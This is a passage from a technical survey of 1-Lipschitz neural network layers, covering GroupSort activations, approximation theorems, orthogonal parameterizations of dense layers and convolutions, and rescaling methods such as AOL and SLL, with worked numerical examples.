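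GroupSort extends the idea to groups of any size by sorting the values within each group. Its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which reorders a gradient without changing its length. In the MNIST experiment, a GroupSort network came much closer to the allowed slope of 10 than the ReLU network. Sorting an entire layer at once, called FullSort, adds no expressive power because a series of MaxMin layers can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. FullSort can represent some functions more compactly, but Anil and colleagues found that it was often harder to train.

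The absolute value can also serve as an activation. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it flips the signs of some gradient entries without changing their sizes. It folds space along the coordinate axes. Under a spectral norm constraint, it is as expressive as MaxMin. A network can sort $(a, b)$ by rotating the pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of the coordinate proportional to $a - b$, and rotating back.

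The Householder activation folds the plane along a line that can be learned in training. Given a unit vector $v$, it leaves $z$ unchanged if $v^\top z \ge 0$ and otherwise returns the mirror image $z - 2(v^\top z)v$. With $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the fold is along the diagonal and the activation is MaxMin. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers, includes the absolute value, MaxMin and Householder activations, and corrects a scale error in earlier code for the Householder activation.

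### What constrained networks can represent

Classical theorems say that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, but their proofs typically use large weights. Anil and colleagues proved the first such theorem for networks with constrained norms. They start from a general condition. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions with one output can approximate every other such function on a closed and bounded set if:

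- the maximum and minimum of any two members also belong to the family;
- for any two points, and any two target values no further apart than the points are, some member takes those values at those points.

A linear function satisfies the second condition, and MaxMin ensures the first. We can compute the maximum of two networks $f$ and $g$ by running them side by side, applying MaxMin to the pair $(f(x), g(x))$ and keeping the first output.

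The resulting theorem is that GroupSort networks with groups of two can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, under two constraints on their weights. When the distance between inputs is Euclidean, each row of the first weight matrix must have Euclidean length at most 1. In every later matrix, the absolute values in each row must sum to at most 1.

This constraint differs from the spectral norm constraint that most certified classifiers use. The proof doesn't extend to that case, because vertically stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix of norm $\sqrt{2}$. Anil and colleagues left the spectral case open. They covered functions with several outputs only when both input and output distances are measured in ℓ∞.

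The theorem also doesn't give the size of the network. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) estimate it under similar row-sum constraints in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*. For a function of $q$ inputs with smoothness $\alpha \ge 1$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-q/\alpha}$ weights. The networks' Lipschitz constants stay below a fixed limit, though not necessarily 1. With ten inputs and $\alpha = 2$, halving the error takes about 32 times as many weights. For images with thousands of inputs, the worst-case network would be far too large to build, so the estimate is a poor guide to the size of practical classifiers.

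Skip connections offer a way to keep ReLU. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers of the form

$$x \mapsto x - \tau\, W^\top \mathrm{relu}(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

The layer takes one step of gradient descent on a convex function, and the limit on $\tau$ keeps the step 1-Lipschitz. CPL and SLL, two layers used in certified classifiers, have this form. With $W = (-1 \;\; 1)/\sqrt{2}$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, the layer computes MaxMin exactly. For the pair $(-1, 3)$, $Wx$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, and the correction adds 4 to the first number and subtracts 4 from the second, giving $(3, -1)$. If the larger number is already first, ReLU returns zero and the skip connection passes the pair through unchanged.

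These layers can build maxima and minima, so Murari and colleagues could use the same general condition to prove that networks with such layers approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Their first theorem does not explicitly limit the norm of the input layer. It requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is difficult to enforce in practice. Their second theorem uses explicit constraints throughout and needs a width of only $d + 3$ for $d$ inputs, but it adds specially constrained linear layers between the residual ones. Murari and colleagues also approximate functions with several outputs, but they do not constrain the approximating networks to be 1-Lipschitz.

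In October 2026, Brau and colleagues described the case of several outputs as unknown. A month later, *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) settled it for Euclidean distance. It proves that plain ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set, with any number of inputs and outputs. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

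Goujon's construction shows how depth can recover slope. It pads each sample input $x_i$ with zeros to form $(x_i, 0)$, then makes a quarter turn towards $(0, y_i)$ in $J$ equal steps, where $y_i$ is the desired output. Each step shrinks distances by a factor of $\cos(\pi/2J)$, so the whole turn keeps $\cos(\pi/2J)^J$ of the scale, which is 50% with 2 steps, 88% with 10 and 99% with 100. Each step requires many ReLU layers that each clip selected directions and leave the rest unchanged.

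This result is compatible with the theorem of Anil and colleagues, because no constrained ReLU network equals $|x|$, but a deep enough one comes as close as desired. It also answers their open question about GroupSort. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that GroupSort can reproduce ReLU. If a unit is paired with a constant zero, MaxMin returns $\max(x, 0)$ as its first value, and the next layer can ignore the second. The extra zeros in the weight matrices don't change their spectral norms, so Goujon's theorem also holds for MaxMin networks.

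The argument against ReLU is now about efficiency. Goujon's proof allows networks of any width or depth and doesn't show that training would find the right weights. When Anil and colleagues trained networks to fit cone-shaped functions, extra depth helped ReLU networks only slightly, while MaxMin networks of the same depth did much better.

### Replacing normalization, skip connections and pooling

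One unconstrained part is enough to break the bound for a whole network, and ordinary image classifiers contain several. Batch normalization subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.1 makes distances ten times longer. Boissin and colleagues replace it with BatchCentering, which subtracts the mean without dividing. After training, the mean is fixed, so the layer only shifts its input and changes neither distances nor gradients. LayerCentering similarly replaces layer normalization, which stretches distances without limit as the variance of its input approaches zero.

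Several alternatives to the ordinary skip connection $x + \phi(x)$, which can double distances, keep the bound at 1 if $\phi$ is 1-Lipschitz:

| Skip connection | Output | Effect on gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Convex combination | $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\phi(x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 | Shrinks it where the two branches disagree |
| Channel split | $(x_1, \phi(x_2))$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are halves of the channels | Preserves it if $\phi$ does |
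| ℓ2 average | $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(x)^2}$, for each coordinate | Can shrink it |
| Gradient step | $x - \tau W^\top \mathrm{relu}(Wx+b)$ | Preserves it for some choices of $W$ and $\tau$ |

The convex combination can shrink the gradient, even though it looks like the closest match to the original. If $\phi$ rotates its input by 90 degrees and $\alpha$ is one half, the two branches are at right angles, so one block keeps only 71% of the gradient's length and ten blocks keep 3%. The channel split avoids this because it never adds the two branches together, although each block then transforms only half the channels.

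Pooling layers make an image smaller by summarising small windows of pixels. Average pooling over separate 2 by 2 windows is 1-Lipschitz, but it spreads a gradient $g$ over four pixels as $g/4$ each, which halves its length. Dividing the sum by 2 instead of 4 preserves the length. Max pooling also preserves it, by sending the whole gradient to the largest pixel, provided the windows don't overlap. With 3 by 3 windows placed two pixels apart, one pixel can be the largest in four windows. A change to that pixel then appears four times in the output, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is 2.

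A network can also shrink an image without summarising its pixels, by moving the four pixels of each 2 by 2 block into four separate channels. This only reorders the numbers, so it preserves all distances and gradient lengths. Another option is an orthogonal convolution that moves across the image two pixels at a time, which the method of Boissin and colleagues supports directly.

### Orthogonal starting weights

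Researchers first used orthogonal matrices only as starting weights, and later kept the weights orthogonal throughout training. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) used orthogonal starting weights to train a 10,000-layer convolutional network without skip connections or batch normalization. The network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. It used the tanh activation, whose slope is close to 1 for small inputs, and the researchers chose the scale of the starting weights so that signals neither died out nor became chaotic.

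To isolate the effect of orthogonality, Xiao and colleagues trained a 4,000-layer network on MNIST twice, starting once from independent Gaussian weights and once from orthogonal weights with the same variance. With the Gaussian start, accuracy was still below 60% after 90,000 training steps. With the orthogonal start, it passed 60% after one pass through the data and reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

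Orthogonality alone didn't give good accuracy on new images. When the initial filters spread their weight over neighbouring pixels, spatial detail faded with depth, and a 2,048-layer network reached only about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues therefore introduced Delta-Orthogonal initialization, which puts an orthogonal matrix at the centre of each filter and zeros everywhere else. At the start of training, each layer then mixes the channels within each pixel but doesn't mix information between pixels.

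The extreme depth did not itself improve accuracy, which levelled off after tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that kept the images at a higher resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that good initialization can make a very deep network trainable.

Orthogonal initialization also doesn't guarantee that the trained network will be orthogonal, because training can change the layers' norms. If the spectral norm of each of 10,000 layers drifts from 1 to 1.001, the product of the norms, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, grows to about 22,000. Such a network may still classify well, but its robustness certificates would be useless. Constraining the layers throughout training keeps the bound at 1 after every update, but each update then takes more computation. Li and colleagues adapted Xiao and colleagues' method for generating orthogonal initial filters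 into a parameterization that keeps a convolution orthogonal throughout training.

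## Constraining a dense weight matrix

A dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, is the simplest to constrain throughout training because its weights form an ordinary matrix with no repeating pattern. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, in the formula that produces the weights, or in the optimizer's update step. A penalty in the loss only encourages small norms, while the other two approaches can guarantee them.

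### A penalty in the loss

Parseval networks, which Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty equals $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i(\sigma_i^2 - 1)^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, so it is zero only when they all equal 1.

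The classification loss also acts on the weights and can move their singular values away from 1. Suppose $\beta = 1/2$ and the classification loss falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in some singular value $\sigma$. Training settles where the penalty's opposing slope, $\sigma(\sigma^2 - 1)$, is also 0.1, which happens at $\sigma \approx 1.047$. Over twenty such layers the product bound is 2.5, so certificates computed with $L = 1$ would be 2.5 times larger than the bound supports. One can instead measure the norms after training and use the resulting bound, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that this bound will be small.

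The penalty is closely related to an exact method. Brau and colleagues show that one gradient step on the penalty alone, with $\beta$ and the learning rate both set to 1/2, gives

$$W \leftarrow W\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - W^\top W)\right).$$

This is one step of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix nearest to a given one. Enough steps would make $W$ orthogonal to any desired precision, but running that many after each weight update would take too much computation. Parseval networks therefore run only a few, which leaves their weight matrices approximately orthogonal.

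### Formulas that produce orthogonal matrices

A parameterization lets the optimizer change a matrix $\theta$ freely and computes the layer's weights from it as $W = \Phi(\theta)$. If every output of $\Phi$ is orthogonal, the layer stays orthogonal throughout training. Training requires evaluating $\Phi$ and differentiating through it at every step, for every layer. After training, $W$ can be computed once and stored, so a dense layer makes predictions as fast as an unconstrained one.

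The table below lists the main choices of $\Phi$. In the Cayley and exponential rows, $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric ($A^\top = -A$).

| Map | Formula for $W$ | Main work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björck–Bowie | Repeat $W \leftarrow W(I + \frac{1}{2}(I - W^\top W))$ | Two matrix products per step | Slow if $\theta$ has small singular values |
| Polar factor | $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$ | An inverse square root | Unstable if $\theta$ is nearly singular |
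| QR | $Q$, where $\theta = QR$ and $R$ is upper triangular | Orthogonalizing the columns in turn | Hard to run in parallel |
| Cholesky | $\theta L^{-\top}$, where $\theta^\top\theta = LL^\top$ and $L$ is lower triangular | A factorization and a triangular solve | Loses precision if columns are nearly parallel |
| Cayley | $(I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$ | A matrix inverse | Cannot produce an eigenvalue of −1 |
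| Exponential | $I + A + \frac{A^2}{2!} + \frac{A^3}{3!} + \cdots$ | One matrix product per term | Only approximately orthogonal when cut short |
| Block reflector | $I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$, with $\theta$ tall | The inverse of a smaller matrix | Produces only symmetric matrices |

For a square layer, most of this work grows with the cube of the width, so doubling the width requires about eight times as many operations.

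The Björck–Bowie iteration leaves the singular directions of the matrix alone and changes each singular value separately, by the rule

$$\sigma \;\to\; \frac{\sigma(3 - \sigma^2)}{2}.$$

A singular value of 0.5 moves to 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Near 1, each step roughly squares the remaining error. Small values take longer because each step multiplies them by only about 1.5. After three steps, 0.1 has reached 0.33. A value of 0.01 needs about ten steps to reach 0.5, and a value of zero never changes.

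Large values are more dangerous, since 3 would jump to −9 and then to 351. Implementations therefore divide the matrix by its spectral norm first. Starting from values between 0 and 1, the iteration never overshoots 1, so stopping early leaves the layer 1-Lipschitz but not quite orthogonal. The *Technical Appendix* of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) describes three steps as often enough during training, with about 15 for the final weights. Boissin and colleagues put the number needed for convergence at 12 to 25. (Muon, an optimizer for language models, uses a similar iteration on the weight updates instead of the weights.)

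The polar factor is the matrix that Björck–Bowie approaches. LOT, an orthogonal layer from 2022, computes it with ten steps of a Newton iteration that starts from $Y_0 = \theta^\top\theta$ and $Z_0 = I$:

$$Y_{i+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}Y_i(3I - Z_iY_i), \qquad Z_{i+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(3I - Z_iY_i)Z_i.$$

$Z_i$ approaches the inverse square root and $Y_i$ the square root. If $\theta^\top\theta$ is the single number 0.25, for example, $Y_i$ approaches 0.5 and $Z_i$ approaches 2. (Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, give the inverse square root as the limit of $Y_i$, which is a slip.)

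QR works through the columns from left to right. It scales the first to length 1, removes from the second any part that lies along the first, scales what is left, and so on. Boissin and colleagues fix the signs so that the diagonal of $R$ is positive, which makes the answer unique. Cholesky computes the same matrix, and standard linear algebra libraries run it very efficiently. The Cholesky version used by Boissin and colleagues orthogonalizes rows instead of columns and adds a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the identity before factorizing, so that the factorization can't fail. As a result, a singular value $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$ instead of 1. The difference is negligible for most values, but with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a singular value of 0.01 only rises to 0.71.

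The Cayley transform and the exponential start from a skew-symmetric matrix, which describes a rotation. In two dimensions it has a single free number. The rotation matrix $R$ from the start of the report, which turns the plane by 53 degrees, comes out of both maps:

$$\text{Cayley: } A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{exponential: } A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.927 \\ 0.927 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

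For the exponential, the entry 0.927 is the rotation angle in radians. The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which undoes the rotation, so the product of the two is the identity. In the Cayley transform, transposing swaps $I - A$ with $I + A$, so the product is again the identity.

A computer has to truncate the exponential's infinite series. For this rotation, stopping after $A^2$ gives singular values of 1.089, and stopping after $A^5$ gives 1.0006. Unlike a truncated Björck–Bowie iteration, a truncated exponential can therefore stretch distances. Boissin and colleagues divide $A$ by its spectral norm beforehand so that the terms shrink quickly. This also limits each layer to rotating any plane by at most 1 radian, about 57 degrees.

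Neither map can produce a reflection, which reverses orientation. The Cayley transform also misses half-turns, which it approaches only as the entries of $A$ go to infinity. It needs an extended formula when a layer has more outputs than inputs. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, split the free matrix into a square block $X$ and a remainder $Y$ and compute

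$$Z = X - X^\top + Y^\top Y, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} (I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z) \\ -2Y(I+Z)^{-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

With one input and two outputs, setting $Y = 0.5$ gives the column $(0.6, -0.8)$, which has length 1.

The block reflector, which Lai and colleagues use in their BRO layer, does produce reflections. It reverses every vector in the span of the columns of $\theta$ and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. Applying it twice restores the original vector, so a single block reflector can't rotate the plane by 53 degrees, but two different ones in a row can.

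The maps give quite different answers for the same $\theta$. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 1.618 and 0.618. Björck–Bowie and the polar factor turn it into a clockwise rotation by 27 degrees, which is the closest orthogonal matrix. QR and Cholesky, applied to the columns, give the identity. The exponential gives a clockwise rotation by 57 degrees, and the Cayley transform gives a counterclockwise one by 90. All of these are valid layers. The choice of map affects how a change in $\theta$ moves the weights, and so the course of training, but not the guarantee.

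### Updates that keep the weights orthogonal

In manifold optimization, the network stores an orthogonal matrix $W$ instead of $\theta$, and each optimizer step moves $W$ to another orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. For rotations of the plane, this surface is a circle. An ordinary gradient step follows a straight line, so it leaves the surface.

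The optimizer first computes the ordinary gradient $G$ of the loss with respect to $W$. It then removes the part of $G$ that points off the surface:

$$g = G - W\,\mathrm{sym}(W^\top G), \qquad \mathrm{sym}(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(B + B^\top).$$

The result lies in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface at $W$. At $W = I$ this projection has a simple meaning, because a symmetric change stretches space and a skew-symmetric change rotates it. The projection keeps only the rotation. For example,

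$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad g = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Following $g$ in a straight line would still leave the surface, though more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the matrix $I - 0.1g$ has singular values of 1.005. A thousand such steps would multiply lengths by about 145. The optimizer therefore finishes with a retraction, which maps the step back onto the surface. One retraction uses the exponential:

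$$W_{\text{new}} = W\exp(-\alpha\, W^\top g),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the example this rotates the plane by exactly 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, and the singular values stay at 1.

The Cayley transform and the polar factor also work as retractions. The projUNN method takes an ordinary gradient step, without the tangent projection, and replaces the result with its polar factor. In the example, this gives a rotation of 6.3 degrees. To save time, projUNN approximates the gradient with a low-rank matrix. The image classifier LipNeXt (2026) uses the exponential retraction.

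In exact arithmetic, manifold optimization gives the same guarantee as an orthogonal parameterization. The forward pass uses $W$ directly, and backpropagation doesn't have to pass through an inverse or a long series, but training needs a special optimizer. Brau and colleagues know of no retraction that works directly on a convolution's filter, so whether this approach extends to convolutions is an open question.

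The optimizer can also enforce an upper limit on the spectral norm instead of orthogonality. Prach and Lampert describe a method that, after each update, shrinks every matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Rescaling a matrix without making it orthogonal

A certificate only requires that no singular value exceed 1. Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced for GANs in 2018, ensures this by dividing the matrix by its spectral norm. For $M$, this gives singular values of 1 and 0.382.

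The power method estimates the norm. Starting from the vector $(1, 0)$, its successive estimates for $M$ are 1, 1.581, 1.617 and 1.618. Each step requires two matrix-vector products, so spectral normalization takes much less computation than orthogonalization. During training, one step per update is usually enough because the weights change slowly and the method can start from the previous update's vector.

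However, the estimates approach the true norm from below. Stopping at 1.581 and dividing the weight matrix by it would give a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1.023. The final certificate therefore needs a well-converged estimate.

Prach and Lampert's AOL layer (for "almost-orthogonal Lipschitz") avoids iteration. It multiplies each column of the free matrix $P$ by its own factor:

$$W = PD, \qquad D_{ii} = \Big(\sum_j |P^\top P|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

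The entries of $P^\top P$ are the dot products between the columns of $P$, so a column that overlaps heavily with others shrinks more. For $M$,

$$M^\top M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row sums are 2 and 3, so AOL divides the first column by $\sqrt{2}$ and the second by $\sqrt{3}$. The resulting matrix has singular values 1 and 0.408, so it is slightly closer to orthogonal than the spectrally normalized matrix.

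The proof that AOL never exceeds 1 rests on the inequality $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$. For any vector $w$, it gives

$$\|Pw\|^2 \le \sum_{i,j}|P^\top P|_{ij}\,|w_i||w_j| \le \sum_i\Big(\sum_j|P^\top P|_{ij}\Big)w_i^2.$$

Setting $w = Dv$ turns the right-hand side into $\|v\|^2$. If the columns of $P$ are orthogonal, the inequalities hold with equality and $W$ is orthogonal.

For other matrices, the bound can make the slope smaller than necessary. For example, if three columns of length 1 point 120 degrees apart in the plane, every row sum is 2 and AOL produces two singular values of 0.87. Spectral normalization would make both exactly 1. But AOL gives a strict bound in one pass, while the power method gives an estimate that may be slightly too low.

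### Layers with a built-in activation

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, showed that several of these constructions are solutions of one inequality. Let $T$ be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that, for every vector $v$,

$$\|Wv\|^2 \le \sum_i T_{ii}v_i^2.$$

Then the following two layers are both 1-Lipschitz:

$$x \mapsto WT^{-1/2}x + b, \qquad x \mapsto x - 2WT^{-1}\mathrm{relu}(W^\top x + b).$$

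For the linear layer, setting every $T_{ii}$ to $\|W\|^2$ gives spectral normalization, and setting each $T_{ii}$ to the $i$-th row sum of $|W^\top W|$ gives AOL. An orthogonal layer has $W^\top W = T = I$.

The residual layer takes slightly more work to check. Let two inputs differ by $\delta$, let $a = W^\top\delta$ be the difference in what the ReLU units receive, and let $s$ be the difference in what they return. ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so $s_i^2 \le a_is_i$ for every unit. Expanding the square and applying the inequality for $T$ gives

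$$\|\delta - 2WT^{-1}s\|^2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|^2 - 4\sum_i \frac{s_i(a_i - s_i)}{T_{ii}} \;\le\; \|\delta\|^2.$$

The same argument works for tanh and sigmoid. It fails for MaxMin inside the layer, because MaxMin mixes coordinates. MaxMin can still follow the layer, and Prach and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that alternating the layer with MaxMin improved performance.

With $T_{ii} = \|W\|^2$, the residual layer is the convex potential layer, or CPL. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, arrived at it by treating a residual network as a series of small steps along a path that obeys

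$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla f(x) + Ax,$$

where $f$ is convex and $A$ is skew-symmetric. The first term never moves two paths apart, and the second rotates them without changing the distance between them. A gradient step on $f$, if it is short enough, gives CPL. For the rotation, the naive step $x + Ax$ would increase distances. A midpoint rule gives the Cayley transform, and the exact solution gives the exponential.

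CPL uses the longest step that the bound allows. When all its units are active, this step multiplies the input's component along the direction that the weight matrix stretches most by −1, which preserves the component's length. Half that step would multiply the component by 0.

SLL, the layer that Araujo and colleagues propose, replaces CPL's single scale with one for each unit:

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

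where the positive numbers $q_i$ are also trained. With equal $q_i$, these are the AOL row sums. For $M$, training can shift the two entries of $T$ from 2 and 3 to other valid pairs. If $q_2/q_1 = 1.618$, both equal 2.618, which is the squared spectral norm, and SLL becomes CPL. SLL needs no power method, but CPL and SLL both multiply by the weight matrix twice, once on each side of the activation, even after training.

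Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer also puts the activation between two matrices, but has no skip connection:

$$h \mapsto \sqrt{2}\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{relu}\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Psi^{-1}Bh + b\big).$$

Here $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix with positive trained entries, and $A$ is no longer skew-symmetric. The extended Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ such that $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$. If both are single numbers, they are the coordinates of a point on the unit circle. With $A = 0.6$ and $B = 0.8$, the layer's steepest slope is $2AB = 0.96$, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when $A = B$. Either of the layer's two weight matrices can stretch distances on its own, as long as the other compensates.

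This compensation lets the layer account for interactions that the product bound ignores. Fazlyab and colleagues showed in 2019 how to compute a much tighter bound for a whole network by solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices, but this is feasible only for fairly small networks. Wang and Manchester prove that a network satisfies this tighter bound if and only if its weights have a form equivalent to a chain of Sandwich layers. They also prove that a Sandwich layer without its activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz linear map, orthogonal or not.

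Despite that flexibility, Sandwich layers can be hard to train. The appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* reports severe vanishing gradients in a small convolutional network built from them. The gradient's length fell from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first. Prach and colleagues therefore left Sandwich out of their main comparison, although Wang and Manchester had reported that it achieved better certified accuracy than earlier methods.

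### Why rescaled layers can end up nearly orthogonal

Prach and Lampert compared $J^\top J$ with the identity matrix, where $J$ is the Jacobian of a layer in a trained AOL network. Most of the diagonal entries they plotted were close to 1, and most others were very close to 0. In a second architecture, they compared an AOL layer with the same layer trained without a constraint. The unconstrained layer was clearly not orthogonal, while the AOL layer had only a few noticeable deviations from orthogonality.

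Their explanation is that AOL shrinks overlapping columns, which narrows the range of scores the network can produce. A loss that rewards wide margins therefore favours columns that don't overlap. Araujo and colleagues add a theoretical reason, which is that among all column scalings that satisfy the row-sum test behind AOL, AOL's brings the matrix closest to orthogonal. This result doesn't extend to spectral normalization, which doesn't have to pass that test and does better on the three columns 120 degrees apart.

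Prach and Lampert started these layers from orthogonal weights, so the experiment shows only that training kept the weights close to orthogonal, not that it moves arbitrary weights towards orthogonality.

CPL and SLL create a similar incentive. If the columns of $W$ are orthogonal, each active unit in SLL reflects its input across a plane, and the layer preserves gradient length whichever units are active. The same holds for CPL if the columns also have equal lengths. Layers with overlapping columns lose this property. For example, an SLL layer built from $M$ with equal $q_i$ removes the first coordinate of any input change when only the first unit is active.

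Training that favors orthogonality may still leave a layer some way from orthogonal. Meunier and colleagues suspect that their CPL networks have Lipschitz constants below 1, which would help explain why the networks resist attacks better than their certificates indicate. But if margin training generally keeps rescaled layers close to orthogonal, as it did in the AOL layers, a classifier could get most of the benefit of orthogonality without computing an inverse or running a long iteration at every step.

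## Constraining a convolution

A convolution is harder to constrain than a dense layer because its trained weights are small filters, while the constraint applies to the much larger matrix that those filters define. In a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels, 3 by 3 filters and 32 by 32 images, the filters hold 36,864 numbers, but the full matrix is 65,536 by 65,536, with about 4.3 billion entries. Orthogonalizing a matrix of that size at every training step is impractical, and the result would usually no longer correspond to small filters.

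### Why an orthogonal kernel is not enough

One shortcut is to orthogonalize the filters instead. In the example, this means reshaping them into a matrix with 64 rows, one for each output channel, and 576 columns, one for each number in a 3 by 3 patch of the input. Any method for dense layers can then make the rows perpendicular and of length 1. Li and colleagues call this reshaped kernel orthogonalization, or RKO.

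A small one-dimensional case shows why it fails. Let the filter $(0.6, 0.8)$ slide along a signal of four numbers that wraps around at the end. The layer's matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix like this one, with the same value along each diagonal, is called a Toeplitz matrix. The reshaped kernel is the single row $(0.6 \;\; 0.8)$, which has length 1 and is therefore orthogonal. But the layer multiplies the constant signal $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ by 1.4 and shrinks the alternating signal $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ to a fifth of its length. The layer's singular values are 1.4, 1, 1 and 0.2.

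The patches overlap, so neighbouring rows share an input, and their dot product is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ instead of 0. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2021) describes the layer as two steps, which copy the input into overlapping patches and then multiply each patch by the reshaped kernel. Each step is orthogonal up to a constant factor, but the first enlarges the input and the second shrinks the result, so the whole layer need not be orthogonal.

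With $k \times k$ filters, each pixel enters $k^2$ patches, so the copying step multiplies a vector's norm by $k$. Dividing an orthogonal reshaped kernel by $k$ therefore makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but not orthogonal. In the one-dimensional example the factor is $\sqrt{2}$, and dividing by it gives singular values of 0.99, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.14.

For a single channel, the rows are perpendicular and of length 1 if the filter's autocorrelation,

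$$r(d) = \sum_i k_i k_{i+d},$$

equals 1 at $d = 0$ and 0 at every other distance.

### One channel can only shift

With one input and one output channel, this condition leaves almost no choice of filter. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that when the filter moves one pixel at a time and wraps around to the opposite edge of the image (circular padding), the layer preserves all distances if and only if the filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign, but it can't blur the image or detect edges.

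The theorem holds for images at least $2k-1$ pixels wide and high, and has a short proof using autocorrelation. In one dimension, suppose a filter has two or more nonzero entries, with the first, $a$, and the last, $b$, a distance $d$ apart. No other two nonzero entries are that far apart, so $r(d) = ab \neq 0$ and the layer isn't orthogonal. An orthogonal layer's filter therefore has only one nonzero entry, which must be $1$ or $-1$ because $r(0) = 1$.

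In two dimensions, take the offset from the first nonzero entry to the last in reading order. From any nonzero entry after the first, the same offset leads past the last one, where the filter contains only zeros, so the sum again has a single nonzero product, $ab$. The minimum image size ensures that the two ends of the filter don't meet around the edge and add products that might cancel $ab$. Conversely, a filter whose only nonzero entry is 1 or −1 just moves pixels and may flip their signs, so it preserves all distances.

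Hu and colleagues set no minimum size, and their proof has a gap. They show that the squares of the nonzero entries sum to 1 and that the entries sum to 1 or −1. They then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies only that at least one entry is nonzero, but treat it as an equality. The filter $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ satisfies both of their conditions with four nonzero entries. On a circular signal of length 4 it is a counterexample, because $r(1)$, $r(2)$ and $r(3)$ are all zero. On a signal of length 7 or more, $r(3) = -\tfrac14$ and the filter no longer preserves lengths. The gap doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, since the network uses only shifts, which are orthogonal at any image size.

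The theorem also applies to depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. LipNeXt replaces them with a step that multiplies each pixel's channel values by an orthogonal matrix $R$, shifts some of the resulting channels by one pixel in each of four directions, and multiplies by $R^\top$.

With several channels, orthogonal convolutions can do much more than shift. The table lists six ways to construct them, where $k$ is the width of the filter that training adjusts:

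| Construction | Explicit kernel | Width of the resulting kernel | What one layer cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | Yes | $k$ | Some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions |
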